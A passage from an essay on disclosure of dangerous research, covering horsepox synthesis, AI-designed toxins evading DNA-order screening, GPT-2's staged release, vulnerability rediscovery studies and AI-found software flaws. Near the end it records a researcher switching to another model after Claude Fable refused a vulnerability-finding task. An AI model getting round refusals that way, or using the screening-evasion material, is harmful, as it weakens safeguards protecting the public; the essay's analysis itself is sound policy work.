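Biologists face the same choice, sometimes with much higher stakes. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) discuss information hazards, the risks of spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. They think it can be reasonable to share an easily discovered hazard widely if the likely attackers are few and highly sophisticated. But if there are many unsophisticated attackers, publishing even an easily rediscovered hazard is risky, because many of them couldn't have found it alone.

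Attackers can also learn what is worth trying from a warning that contains no details. Lewis and colleagues cite al-Qaeda, which began its bioterror programme in response to American concern about bioterrorism.

In 2018 a dispute over the horsepox virus showed how hard it can be to tell who would benefit from a paper. David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta published their method for synthesising the virus. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which the world eradicated decades ago and to which almost nobody is now immune. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the Alberta paper made it technically easier to make smallpox.

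The researchers wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Inglesby replied that they could have studied the virus as a vaccine without publishing how they made it. They might not have needed to make it, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said it would have shared its own strain. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, judged the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case even weaker.

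In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) answered that the world is full of talented scientists who "do not need a blueprint". They added that the work still takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. Even if both claims are true, publication could still help a trained scientist with a laboratory who would otherwise have got stuck on a problem that the published research solves.

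DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, expected the synthesis to remain technically difficult after publication, which would limit misuse by some kinds of attacker. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, pointed out that much of the information was already in print. Their conclusion, as corrected in an erratum, was that the horsepox paper might therefore instruct only "experienced actors".

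The two sides were closer than they sounded, since Inglesby was also worried about a determined scientific group rather than amateurs. They disagreed about how reassuring it is that only a few people could use the paper. That would be very reassuring for most crimes, but it is less so for smallpox, because a single outbreak could become a global catastrophe.

More people can also acquire the skills. Critics feared that synthesising such viruses would become routine. Koblentz reported in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020) that the company behind the horsepox work had since synthesised another relative of smallpox, and hardly anyone seemed to notice.

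Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the episode was an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 pursues work that should be left alone. Inglesby saw a similar problem with journals. Several may reject a dangerous paper, but it needs only one to accept it, so he wanted the main review to happen before anyone funds or starts the experiment.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Few published AI attacks could do anything like the damage of smallpox, so a handful of newly capable attackers usually matters less. But a laboratory method takes practical skill that a paper rarely conveys, while anyone with suitable hardware can run a copied program. Releasing AI code may therefore help many people who would be unable to carry out a laboratory method.

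### Attacks already in use

The case against publishing is weakest when attackers already have the result. Secrecy then protects them, because their victims don't know what to look for. Rescorla conceded that disclosing a flaw that attackers are already using has an immediate benefit as well as a downside. But he thought that someone who finds a flaw and has no evidence that it is being used should assume she is the first to find it, since rediscovery is rare.

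That advice works only if secret attacks come to light. Rescorla cited an estimate that attackers' secrets leak in about a month, but his source was a message to the Full Disclosure mailing list, and such an average can't include attacks that were never noticed. A gang that breaks into thousands of machines will probably attract attention, but a spy agency that chooses its targets carefully may not. Someone who extracts training data from a chatbot might look like an ordinary customer, and the company has little reason to search its records for a trick it has never heard of.

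Secrecy can also leave defenders mistaken about how serious a danger is. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise. They obtained permission to publish without its genetic sequence, which kept the sequence from potential attackers but also from most of the groups that could have worked on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their tests contradicted the claim about antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues suggest that at least limited disclosure might have been better. The other laboratories needed the strains to correct the mistake, but they didn't need the sequence to be published.

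## The case for telling defenders first

Someone who wants to give defenders a head start could tell only the defenders. With publication, defenders and attackers can learn of the result on the same day, whereas a private warning lets defenders start work while most attackers still don't know there is anything to look for. People who take this position usually want to publish eventually, once defenders are ready or further delay looks more dangerous than publishing.

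The case for telling defenders first combines the main worry of each camp. Doing nothing is risky because capable attackers may be close to finding the result themselves, and publishing immediately is risky because less capable attackers learn from papers. But the case also assumes that the researcher can find the people able to fix the problem and trust them to keep quiet.

### Coordinated disclosure step by step

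In software, the finder first confirms that the flaw is real. Anthropic's models now find thousands of flaws in open-source programs. Its staff or an outside security firm normally reproduces each one, reassesses its severity and looks for an existing fix. Anthropic then sends a detailed private report to the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. The checks matter because maintainers already face a flood of worthless AI-written reports, and every false alarm takes time away from real flaws.

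The maintainers write and test a patch while the finder says nothing in public. The finder usually sets a deadline for disclosure. Under the convention Anthropic follows, the finder discloses a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after the patch if one arrives within that time. For a flaw discovered and reported on 1 March, the deadline would be 30 May. If the maintainers released a patch on 1 April, the finder would publish the details in mid-May.

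The 90 days give the maintainers time to write the patch and a reason to finish it, and the 45 days give users time to install it. The advisory released with the patch normally lists the versions to replace but doesn't explain how to attack them. A skilled attacker can often work that out from the patch, so holding back the details mainly protects users from attackers who can't.

If the 90 days run out without a patch, the finder publishes anyway. Publication exposes the people the process was meant to protect, but the threat of it can still reduce harm overall. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) explain why in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a planner who cares about the total cost to society decides how long the flaw stays secret, and the software company then decides when to release a patch. Working faster costs the company more, but it bears only part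 of its customers' losses from attacks, so it typically releases the patch later than is best for society. A deadline speeds it up because losses rise after publication and the company bears some of them.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, writing a patch in t days costs the company $8.1 million divided by t. Customers lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret, because an attacker might find it, and $10,000 a day once it is public. The losses stop when the patch arrives, and the company bears a quarter of them.

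| | Patch ready | Cost of writing it | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | day 57 | $142,000 | $570,000 | $712,000 |
| Publish after 90 days | day 90 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| Never publish | day 180 | $45,000 | $180,000 | $225,000 |

Without a deadline, the company takes 180 days, because each day of delay costs it only $250. With a 90-day deadline, each day late would cost it $2,500 and save at most $1,000 in development, so it finishes on time. Immediate publication produces the fastest patch, but customers spend 57 days exposed to attackers who know about the flaw. The best deadline is 90 days only because of the numbers chosen. If attackers were more likely to find the flaw on their own, losses while the flaw was secret would be higher and the best deadline would be shorter.

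Arora, Telang and Xu also consider workarounds, steps that some users can take without a patch. Workarounds give the planner more leverage, so the best secret period is shorter. But they can also raise the total cost, because earlier publication helps only the users who can apply a workaround and exposes the rest. A longer secret period also doesn't always lead to a better patch.

All this assumes a company that could write a patch but would rather take its time, which wasn't the case with GPT-2 because there was no patch to write.

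### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in a post titled *Better language models and their implications*, which described the company's release plan as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is an older name for coordinated disclosure. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abusive posts. It published a technical paper, a small version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions.

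OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model. It claimed only that its approach would initially limit how many organisations could do so and give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and giving society time to adapt.

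OpenAI's approach in February hardly counted as telling defenders first, because everyone, including capable attackers, could read the paper, and almost no defender could study the model OpenAI was worried about. The plan became more like coordinated disclosure in May, when OpenAI said it was sharing the larger versions with partners in AI and security. It also published hundreds of thousands of sample texts from every size of the model, so that people could work on detecting its output without having the model.

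The first public version had 124 million parameters (another word for weights), and OpenAI followed it with versions of 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the project, presents the gaps between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also considered other people's progress, and released the May version partly because it thought many groups could already train something similar.

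By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to CSET, one independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced on Twitter that he had replicated the model and intended to release his version in defiance of OpenAI. OpenAI reported that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face and the Grover team had also chosen to hold back their largest models. The delay had lasted six months partly because other organisations that could have ended it decided not to. But Gokaslan and Cohen, the two students at Brown University, published their own version that year.

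Four research organisations studied the unreleased full version of GPT-2. Researchers at one of them, Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of its text. In November, OpenAI reported an average score of 6.91 out of 10 for the full model, against 6.72 for the version already public, and took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for several ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

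Defenders gained less from the nine months. OpenAI's own detector could identify about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.99% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of each kind would catch 95 of them but also flag 495 human-written ones, so about five in six of the articles it flagged would be human-written. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag only about ten.

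OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not see every threat. The delay may have worked, but OpenAI could have reported the same thing if GPT-2 had never been very useful to criminals, or if they had used it without anyone noticing. By November other groups had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was completing its plan partly to provide a test case for future developers. GPT-2 was a fairly successful test of whether staged release can be organised, but it is weak evidence that the time gained protected anyone.

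### Screening orders for DNA

A later case involved something much closer to a patch. Laboratories usually order DNA from companies that make it to specification. These companies use software that compares each order with known dangerous sequences, such as those for toxins, and flags anything suspicious. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, began to worry in autumn 2023 that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered toxins that this software would miss. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann worked with two leading suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test the idea on computers, and found that the altered sequences got through.

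In deciding whom they could safely tell, the team thought it reasonable to include anyone who already had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since keeping the secret from such a person would achieve little. This is a sensible way to limit what a new member learns, but it doesn't test trustworthiness, because a capable attacker might also qualify.

The researchers contacted the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, and biosecurity experts in federal agencies (AIChE, *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity*, 2025). For ten months they worked in confidence with suppliers, makers of screening software and others on ways to test and improve the software. Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that they delayed publication until the patches were in place and widely adopted. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening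 against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported the weakness and the repair in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the project began.

Screening improved a great deal after most vendors upgraded their software. Before the upgrades, one tool caught only about 23% of the altered sequences, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Afterward, average detection reached 72%. Because the first figure is for a single tool and the second is an average, a typical tool may have improved by less than the difference between them. The remaining 28% is a poor estimate of the share of dangerous orders that would get through, because nobody manufactured the altered proteins and some would probably not have worked as toxins.

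In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), the same team later gave the patched tools a harder test. Two of the four performed robustly without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the ones they replaced. The team also cites laboratory work on harmless proteins, which suggests that the design tools tested may not be good enough to make a working protein that also evades the updated software. But the team expects the current approach to fail if design tools improve far enough, and the approach that would replace it is not ready for use. The head start allowed defenders to repair this weakness, but they will need a different kind of defence before the repair stops working.

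Even after the patches, the team did not publish everything. Some of the officials and experts they consulted wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. As a compromise, the team sorted its data and code into tiers by danger. Researchers who want the sensitive tiers apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, giving their identity, affiliation and purpose. A committee of experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that can require secrecy. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the arrangement, which includes rules for releasing material once the danger has passed.

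Horvitz thinks other fields could copy this model, but many of them would lack the advantages of DNA screening. An attacker who orders custom DNA has to get past a supplier, and a fairly small number of software makers protect many suppliers. The suppliers could update their screening without asking their customers to do anything. This defence doesn't help against a supplier that does no screening, but it is much easier to organise than teaching everyone to recognise fake text.

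### Leaks and the choice of recipients

Embargoes leak, and the risk grows with the number of people who know. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that somebody does is about 4% with four recipients and 39% with 50. In 2026 an embargo on flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites, leaked before its planned end. Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's computers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Research on a model's social effects generally takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

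A private warning still helps if it leaks, because defenders keep the time they had before the leak. If the finder notices the leak, she can publish immediately so that everyone else can start too. An unnoticed leak is worse, and can be worse than open publication, because attackers have the result while defenders outside the embargo don't know about it. A leak of model weights is also harder to recover from than a leak about a software flaw. Patches gradually make the flaw useless, but a developer can't recall or alter copies of a model on other people's computers.

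Sharing a result with only a small circle prevents leaks, but the circle may be badly chosen. A developer may prefer friendly partners or not know whom to ask. OpenAI found it hard to identify the right contacts at organisations with similar models. Outside researchers who depend on a developer for access may also hesitate to report embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, which would reduce this pressure and bring in a wider range of users. The IBBIS committee does something similar for the protein data. But a board needs time to assess applicants, and the delay could use up much of the defenders' head start if capable attackers are only weeks away. The board may also fail to recognise an unfamiliar kind of expert as a defender.

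Early access also tends to favour large organisations, as it did under Project Glasswing. A small hospital may learn of a flaw only when the patch appears, at the same time as attackers do. The usual reply is that the hospital doesn't need early access if its supplier has it. Anthropic argues that fixing its partners' software protects the many organisations that rely on it. This is convincing when the supplier can make the repair, as it could for DNA screening, but less so when each organisation must change its own procedures, because those without early access start later than the rest.

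### Pressure without publicity

Supporters of full disclosure would add that a private warning gives a company no reason to hurry. In software, the deadline largely solves this problem, since a company that ignores the warning will face publicity on a known date. AI has no settled equivalent. A fixed 90-day limit would have been harmful in the protein case, where the confidential work took ten months. Attackers would have been free to use the weakness while screening tools still missed many altered toxins.

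The suppliers there seem to have cooperated without any threat, and they had good reason to, since their business depends on people trusting them not to sell dangerous DNA. A company whose customers never find out about attacks has less to lose from delay. It would make sense to set a deadline in both cases and extend it only while defenders can show progress. Extensions give defenders some influence over when the public learns of the danger, so it would help if someone other than the finder or the company judged their progress.

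### When the public is the defender

None of these arrangements helps much when anyone might need protection, as with calls in a faked voice, because nobody can tell the whole public privately. Shevlane and Dafoe also doubt the suggestion that researchers should simply warn society about machine-written text. Constant suspicion is a burden, and it may lead people to distrust true information as well. Detecting fake voices automatically could require companies to monitor calls and pay for a lot of computing, and it might flag ordinary conversations.

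A researcher can still warn defenders without handing over the means of attack. Banks could learn to confirm large transfers by a second route without anyone releasing a better voice-cloning tool, and telling the banks first might give them time to change their procedures. But a public warning without details is hard to check. The EFF, a digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI in February 2019 for hinting at dangers without backing up its claims. The small public version of GPT-2 partly answered that complaint, because people could try it and judge what a larger one might do. A vague warning can also prompt capable attackers to look for the method themselves.

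## How soon capable attackers find the same result

Anyone who argues from a head start is guessing how long the result would have stayed secret if the researcher had not published it. Rescorla inferred this from the overall rate at which people found flaws. Later researchers counted how often two parties found the same flaw. Two teams working independently released the best-known counts in the same week of March 2017.

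### A stockpile of private exploits

Some companies find software flaws, write exploits for them and sell the exploits to governments. One such company let the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examine its collection. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 of its exploits from 2002 to 2016. All relied on zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no publicly released patch. The company held back another 20 to 30 recent exploits as too sensitive.

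Ablon and Bogart checked whether each flaw had since appeared in a security advisory, a patch or a public discussion. By March 2016, 83 of the 207 were publicly known, including eight that the company had disclosed itself. Another 66 were still secret in current software, and 13 remained in products that no longer received updates. Programmers had removed 21 while revising the code, apparently without noticing them. The status of the other 24 was unclear.

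Ablon and Bogart estimated how long such a secret lasts from the 127 exploits that had a recorded discovery date and were either publicly known or still secret in maintained software. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, because the longest-lasting flaws were still secret and averaging only the public ones would have given too short a lifespan. They estimated an average life of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months and half within about five years, while a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

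It was hard to tell in advance which flaws would last. The type of flaw, the operating system and the availability of the source code made no statistically significant difference, though a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small. Exploits that the company had bought from outsiders did not last as long. Seven of those nine became public, after 1.4 years on average. Perhaps if one outsider could find and sell a flaw, others could find it too, but seven cases are very little evidence.

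The yearly figure people usually quote comes from a separate calculation. Ablon and Bogart divided the 14 years into intervals and calculated the share of the stockpile that outsiders had found and disclosed in each. The median share was 5.76% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. For the full 14 years, treated as a single interval, the share was 40%.

The yearly figure of 5.76% is lower than the average life of 6.9 years would suggest. If flaws become public at a steady rate, that average means about 13.5% do so each year, more than twice the yearly figure. This is probably partly because the rate varied a lot from year to year (the standard deviation was 6.79 percentage points), and a median gives little weight to the worst years. The lifespan estimate also left out flaws in abandoned products and flaws that programmers had removed by accident. So "about 6% a year" describes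 a typical year for one company's stockpile, and the long-run rate may have been higher.

An attacker who finds a flaw still has to write an exploit. The company took a median of 22 days to write one and finished 71% of its exploits within a month. If other capable attackers worked at the same speed, the time they needed to write an exploit would have added about three weeks to the head start.

### Duplicate reports to software makers

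Software makers have a different kind of record. If two people report the same flaw before its patch comes out, the second report is a duplicate. In a 2005 reply to Rescorla, Andy Ozment looked for duplicates by counting how often Microsoft credited more than one finder in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives his average as just under 8% in one place and 6.84% in another.

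Herr and his colleagues extended the method to four pieces of software. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except for some medium-severity flaws in OpenSSL, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
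| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the revised figures from October 2017. The July version put the overall rate at 15% to 20%, partly because it counted some repeated reports of the same Chrome flaws from Google's automated testing system as rediscoveries. The revision still counts cases where Google's system and an outsider found the same flaw. That seems right, since attackers can run similar tools.

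The method misses some rediscoveries. Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta. Once a patch is public, hardly anyone reports the flaw again, so later rediscoveries aren't counted. The method also overcounts, because researchers follow each other's work and may crowd into a program where somebody has just found a flaw. A second discovery made that way isn't fully independent.

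Less serious flaws seem to get more duplicate reports. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that it received duplicates for 16.9% of flaws in its most severe category and for more than 25% in each of the next two. If less serious flaws are also easier to find, which is plausible, the flaws that capable attackers most want may be those that the fewest people rediscover.

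When rediscovery happened, it was usually quick. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second report within a month and only 10.2% within a year. The timing for Android is less certain because its records give only the month. Herr and colleagues say that 13.9% had a second report at one month, but *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017), a summary of the July version, gives the same figure at 60 days.

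### Why the two studies differ

The studies differ most over short periods. After three months, outsiders had disclosed 0.87% of the flaws used by the private exploits, while 9.5% of Chrome flaws and 20.2% of Android flaws had been reported a second time. Herr and colleagues thought that differences in data and method explained much of the difference, but still found it striking.

They differ partly in which flaws they counted. The company kept flaws that it could turn into working exploits, while the software makers' records include many that may be of little use to an attacker. Ablon and Bogart also suggest that exploit sellers and public researchers look for different flaws with different techniques. Automated testing, for example, often finds flaws that a person reading the code would miss, but overlooks others.

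The studies also measured time from different starting points. The duplicates study counted from when somebody reported a flaw, so at least one outsider was already searching that program, perhaps because its maker had begun to offer rewards. The private company may have found its flaws where no public researcher was looking yet.

Neither study covers attacks on AI systems, but they offer some guidance. A researcher who runs a standard method against a popular chatbot is probably in a similar position to people who report Chrome flaws, and should expect others to find the same result. If the result took months of unusual work, the private stockpile may be the better comparison.

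### Overlap between attackers

Both studies measure overlap with people who report what they find. Jason Healey, a cyber-policy scholar at Columbia University, told The Intercept that this was "the wrong way to talk about it". Critics of government stockpiles worry about flaws that the United States and another country, such as Russia, both hold in secret, and those flaws never enter the public record. Healey wanted RAND to compare its data with the collections of other exploit sellers. Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, doubted that duplicate reports in reward programmes represent real-world attacks. But he found the RAND comparison illuminating because one side of it consisted of live exploits, and he said the overlap rate was significantly lower than he and others had expected.

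A leak provided one small piece of direct evidence. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools belonging to the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service. The leak included five serious flaws, and somebody else had already found one of them and used it in attacks. That is a rediscovery rate of 20%, but Herr and colleagues warn against relying on it because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock of flaws leaked.

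If Healey is right, overlap between attackers may be higher than 5.7% a year, because they want similar flaws and have similar resources. But the head-start argument concerns a researcher who might publish and an attacker who would not. The RAND figure may be much too high for that pair, because the overlap can be a large share of one party's flaws and a tiny share of the other's. Suppose an attacker holds 200 secret flaws, public researchers have found 10,000, and 80 flaws are on both lists. The researchers have found 40% of the attacker's flaws, but the chance that the attacker had any given one of theirs is only 0.8%. If there were 50 such attackers and no two shared a flaw, the chance that at least one had it would be 40%. A researcher therefore also needs to know how many capable attackers are searching, and there is no good public count of them.

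Some capable attackers may not need the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker can get an affordable exploit for an unpatched flaw in almost any target. If that is right, warning defenders about one flaw may only make such an attacker switch to another, so the head start helps defenders less than it seems to, even when attackers would soon have found the flaw themselves.

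### From a yearly rate to a waiting time

People who argue for publication tend to say that attackers will have a result in some number of months, whereas the studies mostly report the share of flaws found within a year. If the chance of rediscovery is the same every day, it is easy to convert one into the other. Let p be the share found within a year and T the average wait in years. Then

T = −1 / ln(1 − p)

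and, in the other direction, p = 1 − e^(−1/T).

| Share found within a year | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 5.7% (private exploits, typical year) | 17 years |
| 10.8% (Chrome) | nearly 9 years |
| 21.9% (Android) | 4 years |
| 86% | 6 months |

The last row is for comparison. If capable attackers took six months on average to find a result, they would find 86% of such results within a year, about four times the Android figure. Neither study would have supported such an estimate for a typical software flaw before AI systems could find flaws.

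The formula is reliable only if the rate is steady. Ablon and Bogart did not claim a 17-year wait, and they estimated the average life at 6.9 years. The rate of duplicate reports is clearly not steady. If Chrome's first-month pace had continued, the average wait would have been 14 months and about 58% of the flaws would have had a second report within a year, but only 10.2% did.

Patches may explain the slowdown, because people stop reporting a flaw once it is fixed. If so, people might have kept finding an unpatched flaw at the early pace, and the real wait would be closer to one year than to nine. Or the flaws may differ in difficulty, with several people finding the easy ones within weeks and nobody finding the hard ones for years. The average wait would then be a poor estimate for either kind. Both explanations are probably partly true, and a researcher would do better to ask how hard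 her own result was to find than to apply the average.

Discoveries can also come in clusters. Heartbleed lay in OpenSSL for three years before two groups found it within days of each other. If a second discovery took 17 years on average, fewer than one flaw in a thousand would be found again within five days. Among thousands of flaws, a few such coincidences will occur by chance, and people remember them. But a new tool or sudden interest in a neglected program can also lead several people to the same flaw at once. This seems particularly likely in AI research, where thousands of people get access to the same new model on the same day. It may partly explain why another team published Carlini's model-copying attack only a week after he did. If a result depends on something new, the time since others got access to it is probably a better guide to how soon they will find the result than the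 average life of a software flaw.

### What AI has changed

The 2017 studies cover a period when people did most of the searching, with some help from automated tests. AI systems that can find serious flaws should make rediscovery faster, even if they find flaws at random. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and a researcher and an attacker each find 50 in a year. The chance that the attacker has found any particular one of the researcher's flaws is 5%. If AI lets each of them find 500, that chance rises to 50%. In reality, some flaws are easier to find than others, which makes overlap even more likely.

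On the steady-rate assumption, attackers would have to find flaws 34 times as fast to cut the average wait from 17 years to six months. An increase that large no longer seems absurd. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains a program called rclone, as saying that the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub, the code-hosting site, in its first ten years, then more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters of the reports contained something that needed attention. The monthly rate rose roughly 240-fold, but this is only one project, and the figures cover people who report flaws. Attackers may have increased their searching by more or less than those people have.

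Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models seems to offer a direct measure of rediscovery. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had 37,966 candidate flaws and had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, and the ledger had 7,349 entries (Anthropic, 2026). In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 1,654 entries marked as duplicates (his table gives 1,670), up from two in September. He took the rise to confirm his earlier warning that others would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

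But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a "duplicate" in the ledger is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The sudden rise happened because the company noticed that many of its reported findings repeated each other and relabelled them.

Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger, so Anthropic's models often found the same flaw more than once, and an attacker with a similar model might find it too. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because Anthropic may have searched the same code several times, or a single flaw may have produced several different crashes that looked like separate findings.

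Anthropic publishes no total for the flaws that outsiders also found, and it records these overlaps under other labels. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) provides the nearest thing to a count, having found 18 published findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's ledger listed 202 fixed flaws at the time, so the share would be about 9% if all 18 were among them. Some of the 18 may not be rediscoveries, since programmers sometimes remove a flaw without noticing it. A clearer rediscovery is an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it, according to Garrity (2026) in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*.

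A rate of 9% in less than a year would be close to the older figure for Chrome, and far below the 86% that a six-month wait implies. But defenders wrote those patches, so Healey's objection applies here too. There is even less evidence about attackers. VulnCheck had linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic by November and knew of attacks using only two of them. Its list can't include attacks that nobody noticed, and the attackers in those two cases may have learned of the flaws from the published advisories.

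Nobody seems to have published a 2026 equivalent of the duplicates study for AI searchers. Such a study should be fairly cheap to run. A team could give several models the same programs, prevent them from sharing results, and count the flaws that more than one model finds.

### After a hint

Willison relays an August 2026 account from Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the OCaml compiler. Within about ten minutes of developers sharing a security patch for discussion, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that tested for that type of flaw. The requests contained specially encoded addresses meant to make a server return files outside its public folder. Madhavapeddy was used to such requests taking days to appear, and he concluded that automated programs were monitoring public code for signs of new flaws.

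Madhavapeddy then used his own AI agents to show that a slight hint about a new flaw could be enough for them to find it. When the model Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Whoever sent the requests had probably seen the patch, and the agents had a hint, so this isn't rediscovery. An attacker with no information has to search a whole program, or many programs, without knowing whether there is anything to find. If a program has 1,000 files and a hint points to one of them, the attacker can skip 99.9% of the search and knows that it is worth persisting.

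Reproducing a published result is even easier. After Anthropic described some of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, other people used smaller models to find them too. Like the people who replicated GPT-2, they knew what they were looking for, so their success is weak evidence that anyone using those models would have found the flaws without Anthropic's description.

Independent rediscovery, as when two teams found the same PHP flaws in 2026, is the relevant evidence for the head-start argument. Evidence about hints instead helps a researcher decide how much to reveal without ending the head start. If attackers typically need ten minutes to find a flaw from a hint, developers who discuss a patch in public should assume that capable attackers know the flaw from that moment, however long it would otherwise have stayed secret.

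An AI researcher can give attackers a hint just by announcing that an attack works. If the hard part was thinking of the attack, the announcement may reveal most of the result even without the method. The announcement helps attackers much less if the hard part was carrying out the attack, perhaps because it needs a large training run or data that few people have.

### How long a withheld model stays ahead

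When the dangerous result is a model, attackers may not need to find it themselves, because they can wait for an equally capable open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

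Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. By the institute's estimate, attackers would have been able to download a comparable model between early August and early November. A state able to train or steal one might have had it sooner, and a criminal group without the hardware to run a very large model might have had to wait longer. If developers of open-weight models tune them to do well on familiar tests, the lag in real attacks could also be longer than the lag measured on tests.

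The teams that catch up know that the leader has succeeded, and they can often study its public models. In that respect, the lag better reflects how long it takes to replicate a result than how long it takes to rediscover one.

The lag also affects flaws that only the best models can find. Until open-weight models catch up, relatively few people can search for these flaws, and the companies that control the models can watch for misuse. Once a good enough model is available to download, attackers can search for all of them at once. The time to rediscovery would then shorten for every unpatched flaw, including those that had stayed secret for decades.

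## Whether defenders can use the time

By the UK institute's estimate, Anthropic's partners had four to seven months before attackers could download a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. That is long for a browser maker but short for a hospital with old equipment. Either building a defence or distributing it can take up the whole head start.

A flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, was easy to fix, but the fix was slow to spread. An Anthropic researcher reported the flaw, which let an attacker take over certain servers from the internet without logging in. The Linux kernel's developers released a fix in mid-October 2026 that changed four lines of code. But many organisations get Linux through a distributor, which packages the kernel with other software. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), two of the largest distributions,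 Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still vulnerable on 31 October. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection Anthropic's exploit used, and had already seen scans that seemed to be looking for them.

For those two weeks, anyone could read the four changed lines. Administrators could still protect themselves by switching off multipath TCP, the networking feature involved, and restarting the programs that used it. Hackaday knew of no large-scale attacks. Temporary measures like this can make the time it takes to defend a system much shorter, but only for people who hear about them.

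### How long patching takes

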